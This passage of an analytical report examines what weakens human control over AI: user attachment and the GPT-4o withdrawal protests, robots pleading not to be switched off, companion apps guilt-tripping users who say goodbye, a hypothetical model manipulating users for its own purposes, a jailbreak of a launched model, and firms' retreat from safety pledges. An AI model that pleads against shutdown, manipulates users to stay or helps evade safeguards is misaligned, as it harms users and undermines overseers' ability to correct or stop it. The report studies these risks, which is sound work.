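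In a Gallup survey, respondents who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of reporting a high level of loneliness, after adjusting for other factors. The survey can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier. Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the 16 countries, according to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), so the percentages are rough.

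Trying AI as a companion is also very different from being attached to it. In most countries, young people most often gave the experience a medium rating. Among those who had an AI companion, 45% in Australia rated it highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

The Elon survey comes closer to measuring attachment. It classed 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a broad group that includes people who chat with AI for fun. Of these, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

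Multiplying 27% by 24% gives about 6.5%, so about one in fifteen US adult internet users, or millions of people, would miss these conversations a lot. But the question was about losing AI conversation altogether, so fewer would grieve for one particular model if they could still use another.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o provides the best evidence of what attached users do when a company takes a model away. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users found it unusually warm, sometimes excessively so. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made it too flattering.

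On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Within hours thousands of people were protesting, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

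About a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026), the full reversal took five days, by which time paying subscribers had the model again. Free users did not get it back.

The dispute continued while GPT-4o was in service. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. OpenAI considered this a safety measure, but many GPT-4o users felt that the company was taking their companion away mid-conversation.

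On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that it had built what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people, while Clubic estimated 800,000, because they started from different totals for ChatGPT's users. Only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who had the option. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty subscribed, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

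The protests resumed, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and messages about GPT-4o flooded the live chat when Altman appeared on a podcast. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o* relays a Wired report that users in China threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to the OpenAI investors Microsoft and SoftBank.

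OpenAI didn't switch GPT-4o off completely. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), and a few users built substitutes for the old chatbot that way. The campaign to save GPT-4o was still active in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest of those versions. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, one long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models as an archive. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe. He also complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o obsolete enough to retire but too valuable ever to release.

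### What the protesters wanted

The protesters' posts varied, and many of their complaints would be reasonable from customers of any company. Some commentators nevertheless treated the protesters as deluded.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the first withdrawal of GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person wrote of their companion, Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and lost access to the model without notice.

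Many users also resented having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also demanded rights or fair procedures, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts that used more explicit language about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. So the way OpenAI made the change may have caused a separate grievance, which the company could have avoided by giving notice.

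The sample has serious limits. The posts came from only 381 accounts on one platform, and people who post under a protest hashtag are likely to be more upset than those who don't. Nearly three-fifths of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories. The percentages describe what campaigners wrote and can't be used to estimate how many GPT-4o users were attached to the model.

Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 of the posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to changes, and Wu allowed up to two reasons per post.

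| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of the model's replies | 31% |
| Users' rights, such as choice and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

In 46% of the posts that contained a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they asked for access to GPT-4o, and in about 13%, they objected to portrayals of its users, for example as addicts.

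In the 21% of these posts that matter most for control, users opposed OpenAI's changes to the behavior of a model that was still running, including safety mechanisms and the switching of sensitive conversations to other models. Wu's category also covers complaints that the model had become dull or rigid, so it is impossible to say how many of these users would have rejected a safeguard they thought was necessary.

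Wu's sample is also self-selected, and the average account contributed about ten posts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into categories. When the study appeared in August 2026, Wu had checked only the coding of reasons, using one human coder on 200 posts.

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies. All three models scored between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.2 against 8.4), but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.3 against 9.7). Early in a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell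 to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

The judge may have failed to detect what users missed about the old model. Scripted messages can't reproduce months of shared jokes, and GPT-5-mini was not the model that most subscribers had to move to. But the results suggest how attachment could work against safety. Users can easily notice that a new model is less charming, but they rarely have a chance to see that it is better at recognizing when someone else is suicidal.

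### Whether attachment makes people reject updates

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a system. Once enough people see a model as a companion, a safety update feels to them like losing someone, and their resistance makes the update harder to carry out. Naito concludes that developers should measure attachment before it spreads, introduce changes in stages, and keep the old model available alongside the new one for a while.

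Naito examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the withdrawal and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. English speakers wrote more insults, jokes and criticism of the company. If the difference is real, a company could face much stronger resistance to changing a model in one country than in another, and a single worldwide schedule might suit neither.

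But Naito did not measure whether attached people were less willing to accept an update. The study coded what people expressed in posts that were all reactions to the same withdrawal. It put each post in a single category and, when a post was ambiguous, chose the more emotional category, which would tend to inflate the figures for attachment. A better test would ask attached and unattached users of the same model whether they would accept a particular change, telling only some of them that it was for safety.

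Such a test might find that the explanation matters a great deal. OpenAI presented the August withdrawal as an upgrade, so users who preferred the old model had little reason to put up with the change. Some of them might have been more willing to accept it if the reason had been a defect that put others in danger.

### Why OpenAI yielded once and not twice

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o twice and got different results. This is close to a natural experiment, but the effect of attachment is hard to isolate because several things changed between the two attempts. In January OpenAI gave two weeks' notice, and most people had already moved to newer models, which it had adjusted to please GPT-4o's users.

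The money at stake had also become small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. If 100,000 people each paid $20 a month and all of them left, OpenAI would lose $24 million a year. With Clubic's figure of 800,000, it would lose $192 million. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had just removed the model from nearly everyone and couldn't know how many would leave.

OpenAI publicly cited usage as its reason for retiring GPT-4o. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials said in internal meetings that they had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. OpenAI also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits, some over people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length. So danger probably played some part in the decision. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o as an ageing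 product, never told users that it was too dangerous to keep, and left versions of it available to developers.

The episode shows that attached users can delay the withdrawal of a model by about six months, at least when the company sees no emergency. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a company from switching off a model it believed to be dangerous. If the officials' worries were justified, the delay did harm, because vulnerable people kept talking to GPT-4o during those months. Other users say the model helped them. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* describes a man who credits GPT-4o with helping him manage chronic pain and inspiring him to repair his relationship with his parents.

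The losses users suffer when a model is withdrawn are real, and a company that ignored them would make a worse decision. Counting them erodes the will to control AI only when those responsible stop looking at the danger because the complaints are louder, or when they refuse to withdraw a model whose harms clearly outweigh those losses.

### Machines that ask to stay on

Psychologists were studying people's reluctance to switch off machines long before chatbots became popular. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had about 50 people play a game with a cat-faced robot, then told them to switch it off, which would supposedly erase its memory and personality. People hesitated about three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable as when it had been neither.

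In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked 85 people to do some tasks with a small humanoid robot and then let them choose whether to switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them not to. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no objection. Some of those who left it on said they were respecting the robot's wishes, while others said they were afraid of doing something wrong.

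These people had known the robot for a few minutes, so they can hardly have been attached to it. If a plea from an unfamiliar robot can make almost a third of people hold back from switching it off, a plea from a companion of two years might have a stronger effect. But leaving a toy-sized robot running is harmless, and the experimenters had told people that they were free to choose. Neither experiment tested how operators behave when they have seen evidence of danger and so have a strong reason to press the switch.

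A robot in the room also has a body and a voice, whereas most people know a chatbot as text on a screen. The GPT-4o protests are strong evidence that people can become attached to an AI without a body. But the protesters were resisting someone else's decision and did not have to decide for themselves whether to switch the model off.

### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Some companies benefit from attachment and design their products to keep people talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five cases, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with about 3,300 US adults, these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

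This research shows that manipulative tactics can keep a user in an app for a few more minutes, and curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. Some of the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. The research doesn't show that manipulation creates a lasting bond, and ordinary kindness and good memory may be better at creating one.

Most users don't report such pressure. In the Elon survey, 27% of AI companion users said their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking, and 6% said it at times discouraged them from talking with other people. People are poor at noticing manipulation, so the true figures could be higher. The survey also covered mostly general chatbots, and only 8% of these users had used Character.AI, a dedicated companion service.

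A company that encourages attachment makes its own product harder to change later. Lai describes how users of Replika, a companion app, reacted as if their companions had died when it removed erotic role-play in 2023. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companions on other services. A developer that encouraged attachment may later cite users' distress as a reason not to intervene, even though it helped cause that distress.

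### How attachment could block a safety shutdown

If a company found signs that a popular companion model was manipulating users for the model's own purposes, it might want to switch the model off that day. It couldn't then do most of what made GPT-4o's second withdrawal possible, such as giving two weeks' notice, preparing a warm replacement and waiting until most users had moved on. The model would still have most of its users, and they would have had no time to prepare.

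Attached users could threaten to leave, as GPT-4o's users did. Whether this works depends on how clear the danger is. In the earlier invented figures, oversight has a benefit of 10 and drawbacks of 5, so attachment only has to add slightly more than 5 to the drawbacks to change the decision. If the chance of serious harm is 20% instead of 2%, the benefit is 100 and attachment would have to add more than 95. Attached users are therefore unlikely to prevent a shutdown when the danger is obvious, but they could matter a lot when the evidence is ambiguous, as early signs of misalignment often are.

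Users who are attached to a model could also seek political protection for it. A legislature might require companies to give several months' notice before they retire a model. This would be sensible consumer protection, but it would be dangerous if the law had no exception for emergencies, or if a company had to prove an emergency in court before retiring the model. Some users would support such a law for reasons other than attachment. In November 2026, users petitioned against OpenAI's plan to retire a set of ChatGPT's voices on 11 December, mostly citing choice, professional use and accessibility (*Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, 2026).

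Attached users have an advantage in politics because they care intensely about something that most people ignore. For example, few outsiders had reason to care whether OpenAI kept GPT-4o. If a model threatened the public, everyone else would have a reason to take part, and attached users would be a small minority with an unpopular cause. Their opponents' advantage in numbers would shrink if many people had companions on the same model.

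Published copies of a model would be the most lasting obstacle to control. In Wu's study, only about 4% of the posts with demands asked for long-term preservation or independent use of the model, which includes publishing its weights. If OpenAI published them, nobody could withdraw the model again, whatever researchers later discovered about it. Fans understandably want this because it would protect them from the next unilateral decision. But a company could meet part of that demand by storing the weights without publishing them, which would preserve its ability to stop the model from running.

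Staff or officials who are attached to an AI system would need far fewer allies than protesters to weaken control over it. An engineer who has worked with a model daily for a year might find innocent explanations for a worrying test result. A minister who confides in an AI assistant might ask for one more review before approving its suspension. Both could sincerely believe that they were just being careful.

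No case of this is publicly known, and familiarity with a model doesn't always produce affection for it. In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it "dies soon". Seeing a model's failures every day may make developers less likely than users to become attached to it, a protection that officials outside the industry lack.

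The number of people who must agree to a shutdown affects how easily one attached person can block it. In Horstmann's study, 30% of participants left the pleading robot on. Suppose each of three officials would independently refuse a shutdown at that rate. If all three must agree, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If any one of them can stop the system alone, the shutdown fails only when all three refuse, which has a chance of 0.3³, or about 3%. Real officials would influence one another, and real stakes would change the rate. Letting any of the three stop the system would also cause more unnecessary shutdowns, but these do less harm if the system is only suspended and users can have their companion back the next day.

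## Companies' willingness to pay for safety

Users who are attached to a model cost a company money only occasionally, mostly when it withdraws that model. Other costs of control arise every day. A safety cost is the money, time, computing power or sales that a company gives up for a safeguard. A company can be able to control its AI systems and still decide that doing so costs too much.

### What safety costs

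- Safeguards need staff. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai said its safety centre had more than ten technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no headcount.
- Safeguards use computing power. For example, classifiers, which check conversations for dangerous content, run alongside the main model. Companies publish little about what this costs them.
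- Safeguards take time. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.
- Some safeguards mean turning customers away. Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.
- Some make the product worse. A filter strict enough to stop a would-be weapon maker will also turn away some honest biologists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists strict biology filters among the company's costly choices, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

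These figures are limited, and most come from the companies, which have an interest in making their sacrifices look large. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess what companies spend to protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Without figures covering several years, outsiders can't see directly whether a company has become less willing to pay for safety, so they have to judge from the promises it makes and which ones it drops.

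### Fatigue, competition and revised judgment

Suppose a company gives outside experts two weeks to test each new model before release, then stops after two years. The reason could be fatigue, competition or a revised judgment, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

Fatigue is a growing unwillingness to bear the same burden. The tests still take two weeks and still find problems, but managers who used to accept the wait now resent it. Managers responding to competition, by contrast, would gladly wait if their rivals did too, but see no point in waiting alone. Managers who have revised their judgment have concluded that the tests don't work, perhaps because the experts never found anything that the company's own staff had missed.

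In the rule p × e × L > c, fatigue makes the cost c feel larger without changing it. Competition does raise c, because a two-week delay now loses customers, and it lowers e if a careless rival would cause the same harm anyway. When a company revises its judgment, it lowers its estimate of e because of evidence.

Only fatigue is clearly an erosion of will. Competition can be just as dangerous, but it needs a different remedy, because urging people to care more does little when they already care enough.

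One way to tell the three cases apart is to ask what the company would do if every rival had to run the same tests. A company that stopped because of competition would start testing again and support a law requiring the tests. A company that had revised its judgment would oppose that law, but it could show its evidence and would probably spend the two weeks on a better safeguard. A company that had grown tired of testing would oppose the law without any new evidence and keep the savings.

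Fatigue, competition and new evidence can all make a company less willing to pay for safety, and in practice these causes mix. Managers get tired of spending money on safety for years when rivals don't. Tired managers also have a reason to blame competition or cite new evidence, because either sounds better than fatigue, and they may sincerely believe the explanation they give.

### Why two careful companies might both cut

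The table shows how competition can keep two companies from adopting safeguards they both want. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Company A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts safeguards | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two companies, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma when each must choose whether to keep or cut its safeguards and the payoffs are as follows. If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by cutting them. If B cuts, A gets 1 by keeping and 2 by cutting. Whatever B does, A gets more by cutting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their safeguards.

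An enforceable rule changes the result. If a regulator fines any company that cuts its safeguards, and the fine is worth 2, cutting brings 4 − 2 = 2 when the rival keeps its safeguards and 2 − 2 = 0 when it doesn't. Keeping them brings 3 and 1 in the same two cases, so both companies keep their safeguards and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would have this effect, but if the regulator caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to be above 2.

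The companies might keep their safeguards without a regulator if they competed year after year and could see each other's safeguards. Each could threaten to cut its own permanently if the other ever did. A company that cheated would gain 1 this year and lose 1 in every later year, so it would come out ahead only if it valued each year less than half as much as the one before. In most industries, a company that short-sighted would be unusual. But an AI company might be that short-sighted if it expects the next two years to decide the race. Safeguards inside a laboratory are also hard for a rival to see.

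The table assumes that each company would rather both keep their safeguards than both cut them. A company that never wanted safeguards could still say its rivals forced it to cut them, so that claim needs to be checked against what the company does.

### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first such document from any AI company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

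The policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. For example, a model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons would need filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic activated this set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025.

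Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

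Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and rewrote the whole document.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 safeguards, already in use | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic must have them, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by powerful states | Anthropic must reach it at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
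| Plans for future safeguards | Levels set out in advance | A public "roadmap" of goals that don't bind the company |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular report | A public Risk Report every three to six months |

The Risk Reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses internally and hasn't released. Williams and Freund say that no other leading AI company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

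An appendix describes how Anthropic's actions will depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a very capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay for as long as it takes to match them. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

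Anthropic therefore makes no promise to delay when careless rivals are close behind, which is when the temptation to cut is greatest.

The promise to match careful competitors could still do some good. In the two-company table, if A credibly promises to do whatever B does, B can choose only between 3 for both and 2 for both, so B keeps its safeguards. But Anthropic requires strong evidence about *all* its relevant competitors, so a single secretive company could release it from its promise. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of providing such evidence, the chance that all four did would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

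Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it made clear that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which is more reassuring than silence but doesn't commit the company to pausing.

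### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

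When announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available.

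Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to recognise danger. If declaring that a model had crossed a threshold triggered a pause or very expensive safeguards, staff would be tempted to conclude that it hadn't. This is a good argument against expensive requirements that take effect only when a company itself declares a danger, but it would also apply to almost any safety rule that a company both pays for and judges, including the new ones.

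They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also thought the Risk Reports and the roadmap were valuable, though Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly evaluates its own work.

### Critics of the change

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to act. Admitting to a high risk in a report while going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. If they are right, acting alone is more useful than people who make the competitive argument assume.

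On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including some from safety researchers and accelerationists.

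The accusation of racing is relevant, although we can't infer from the number of signatures why Anthropic changed its policy. In the two-company table, each company responds to pressure from the other. A company near the front of the race also creates that pressure, so competition isn't just something imposed on it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing power and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. In a long reply in autumn 2026, Amodei listed costly choices the company had made for safety, such as delaying the release of its Mythos model and not selling to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

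Both lists can be accurate, because a company can spend heavily on individual safeguards and still refuse to make the largest sacrifice, which is falling behind its competitors.

### Which explanation the documents support

Competition is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic gives it as the main reason for the changes, and the changes are consistent with it. The company kept its existing safeguards, which it says it had introduced "at reasonable costs", and withdrew promises about future safeguards that might have forced it to stop while others continued. However, Anthropic also says in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to competition that it expected.

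If competition is the whole explanation, Anthropic should be pushing hard for rules that bind everyone. In March, Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should. Its record since then has been mixed. Calvin complains that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. But Amodei, in the essay that announced the November delay, called for regulators who could block both releases and internal training.

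Williams and Freund also suggest promises that would have put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A company worried only about competition could have made these promises, so Anthropic's choice not to is weak evidence that it also wanted more freedom.

Other parts of the rewrite reflect a change in Anthropic's judgment. The company gives specific evidence that its thresholds were ambiguous, and it had changed its methods for similar reasons before. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that in 2024 it lengthened the interval between safety evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. But unclear thresholds are a reason to write clearer ones, or to stop earlier when in doubt, not evidence that pausing wouldn't work.

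The evidence for fatigue is weak, but the documents would be unlikely to reveal it. Anthropic has made several small changes that make the policy easier to follow. It lengthened the interval between evaluations. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it stopped requiring that all staff with regular clearance see complete Risk Reports, and required only that at least 200 employees see them. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. A fatigued company would probably make a series of sensible exceptions like these, but so would a company that was learning from experience.

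Other changes made the policy stricter, including the new power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also reports that on 6 October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its own biological weapons filters, almost three months before the roadmap's target of 1 January 2027. A company that had tired of safety work in general probably wouldn't finish such a project early, though it might still have tired of the safety work that slows it down.

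Better evidence would come from internal company data, such as the share of computing power that safety teams receive each year and how often their objections delayed a release. Dropping the promise may also have revealed that Anthropic's will to pause was weak from the start, rather than that it had eroded.

### The July 2026 review of safety commitments

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (7 July 2026) is a radio item from *Here & Now*, which WBUR makes with NPR. The study in the title is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

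The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from published documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The experts could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades.

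Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Compared with the previous edition, published in December 2025, four companies' overall grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. The French company Mistral was new to this edition. The institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer since then, so small changes in the grades may mean little.

The index also concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause if their systems approached a danger line. These are four of the only five companies, out of nine, that had published a safety framework. The fifth, Elon Musk's xAI, received an F overall.

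The other companies' changes resemble Anthropic's. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind has in effect voided the promises to pause in earlier versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta has also retreated. OpenAI's change came first, so Anthropic can't have started the trend, though one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

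The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, which openly admits what it changed, than for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. For those three, the index relies largely on comments from a single reviewer, and it doesn't measure how many promises each company weakened or by how much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its worries. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, also signed the November statement against Anthropic, so the two criticisms aren't fully independent. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

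Some of these companies' promises depend on what competitors do, as do their calls for restraint, which suggests that competition matters to them too. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But according to the index, each would stop only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

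Two companies facing the dilemma above would want such an agreement. But a company that didn't want to stop could safely make the same offer, since it may never have to honour it. How a company responds to proposed laws is a better guide to whether it wants to stop. The reviewers found that at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the leaders' reassuring statements about safety didn't match the companies' positions on legislation. This is evidence that competition alone doesn't explain those two companies' behaviour.

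### Whether safety pays for itself

Customers could remove the dilemma if many of them left a careless company for a careful one. In the table, the result for a company that alone cuts its safeguards might then fall from 4 to 2, and the result for its careful rival might rise from 1 to 3. Each company would do better by keeping its safeguards, whatever the other did, and nobody would need a rule to make them do so.

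Companies are probably most willing to pay for safeguards that protect them as customers. A bank has good reason to choose an AI model that doesn't leak its data, but much less reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from designing a virus. The bank may notice that filter only when it blocks something harmless.

There is little direct evidence that buyers reward the second kind of safeguard. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), an article for business readers, the grades raise questions about how suppliers govern themselves, but this doesn't show that any reader changed supplier. At least one very large customer, the Pentagon, did the opposite and banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Leading companies have also become less willing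 to turn away military customers. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use.

Governments can quickly stop a company from selling a model with weak safeguards. *The AI Landscape* (AI Central, 2026) reports that after Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to write code for attacking software. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access. Anthropic couldn't check the citizenship of so many users, so all customers worldwide lost access to the model for 19 days. It returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

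With a stronger classifier at launch, Anthropic might not have lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best public model. The episode gives every developer of very capable models a commercial reason to test its safeguards properly. But that incentive applies only to flaws the government notices, and outsiders could easily demonstrate this one. A company that did too little to monitor its internal systems would be much harder to catch.

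Investors don't seem to punish caution automatically. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's newly listed shares rose 8% when it announced the November delay. One day's movement in one share is very weak evidence, since many other things could have caused it. Insurers could charge careful developers less, as they do for buildings with fire alarms. There is little public evidence that they do this yet, and they have no long record of AI accidents from which to set the discount.

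Lawsuits give companies another reason to pay for safety. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. In a case about children's safety, a jury found against Meta for $375 million, which is less than the company takes in on an average day.

In the earlier example, where oversight is worth 10 to everyone together and costs the company 5, the company keeps oversight only if it is liable for more than half of the loss from dropping it. Courts might achieve this for harm to individual users, where they can identify the victim and the company can afford to pay, but not for a catastrophe that costs far more than the company is worth. If the loss is 1,000 and the company is worth 100, it bears only a tenth of the loss even if a court takes everything it has.

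## Complacency after a record without disaster

Complacency is a drop in vigilance that comes from a run of good outcomes rather than from evidence that the danger has gone. A company deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price has to estimate how likely the harm is, and it is tempted to lower that estimate after each year without a disaster. In the rule p × e × L > c, complacency lowers p, the company's estimate, while the real chance of harm stays the same.

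Justified trust can look the same as complacency from outside. Suppose two managers each stop reading the payments that their firm's AI agent makes. One has tested for the failure she was worried about by sending the agent 500 forged invoices, all of which it refused. The other has had a year without complaints, which may only mean that no fraudster tried.

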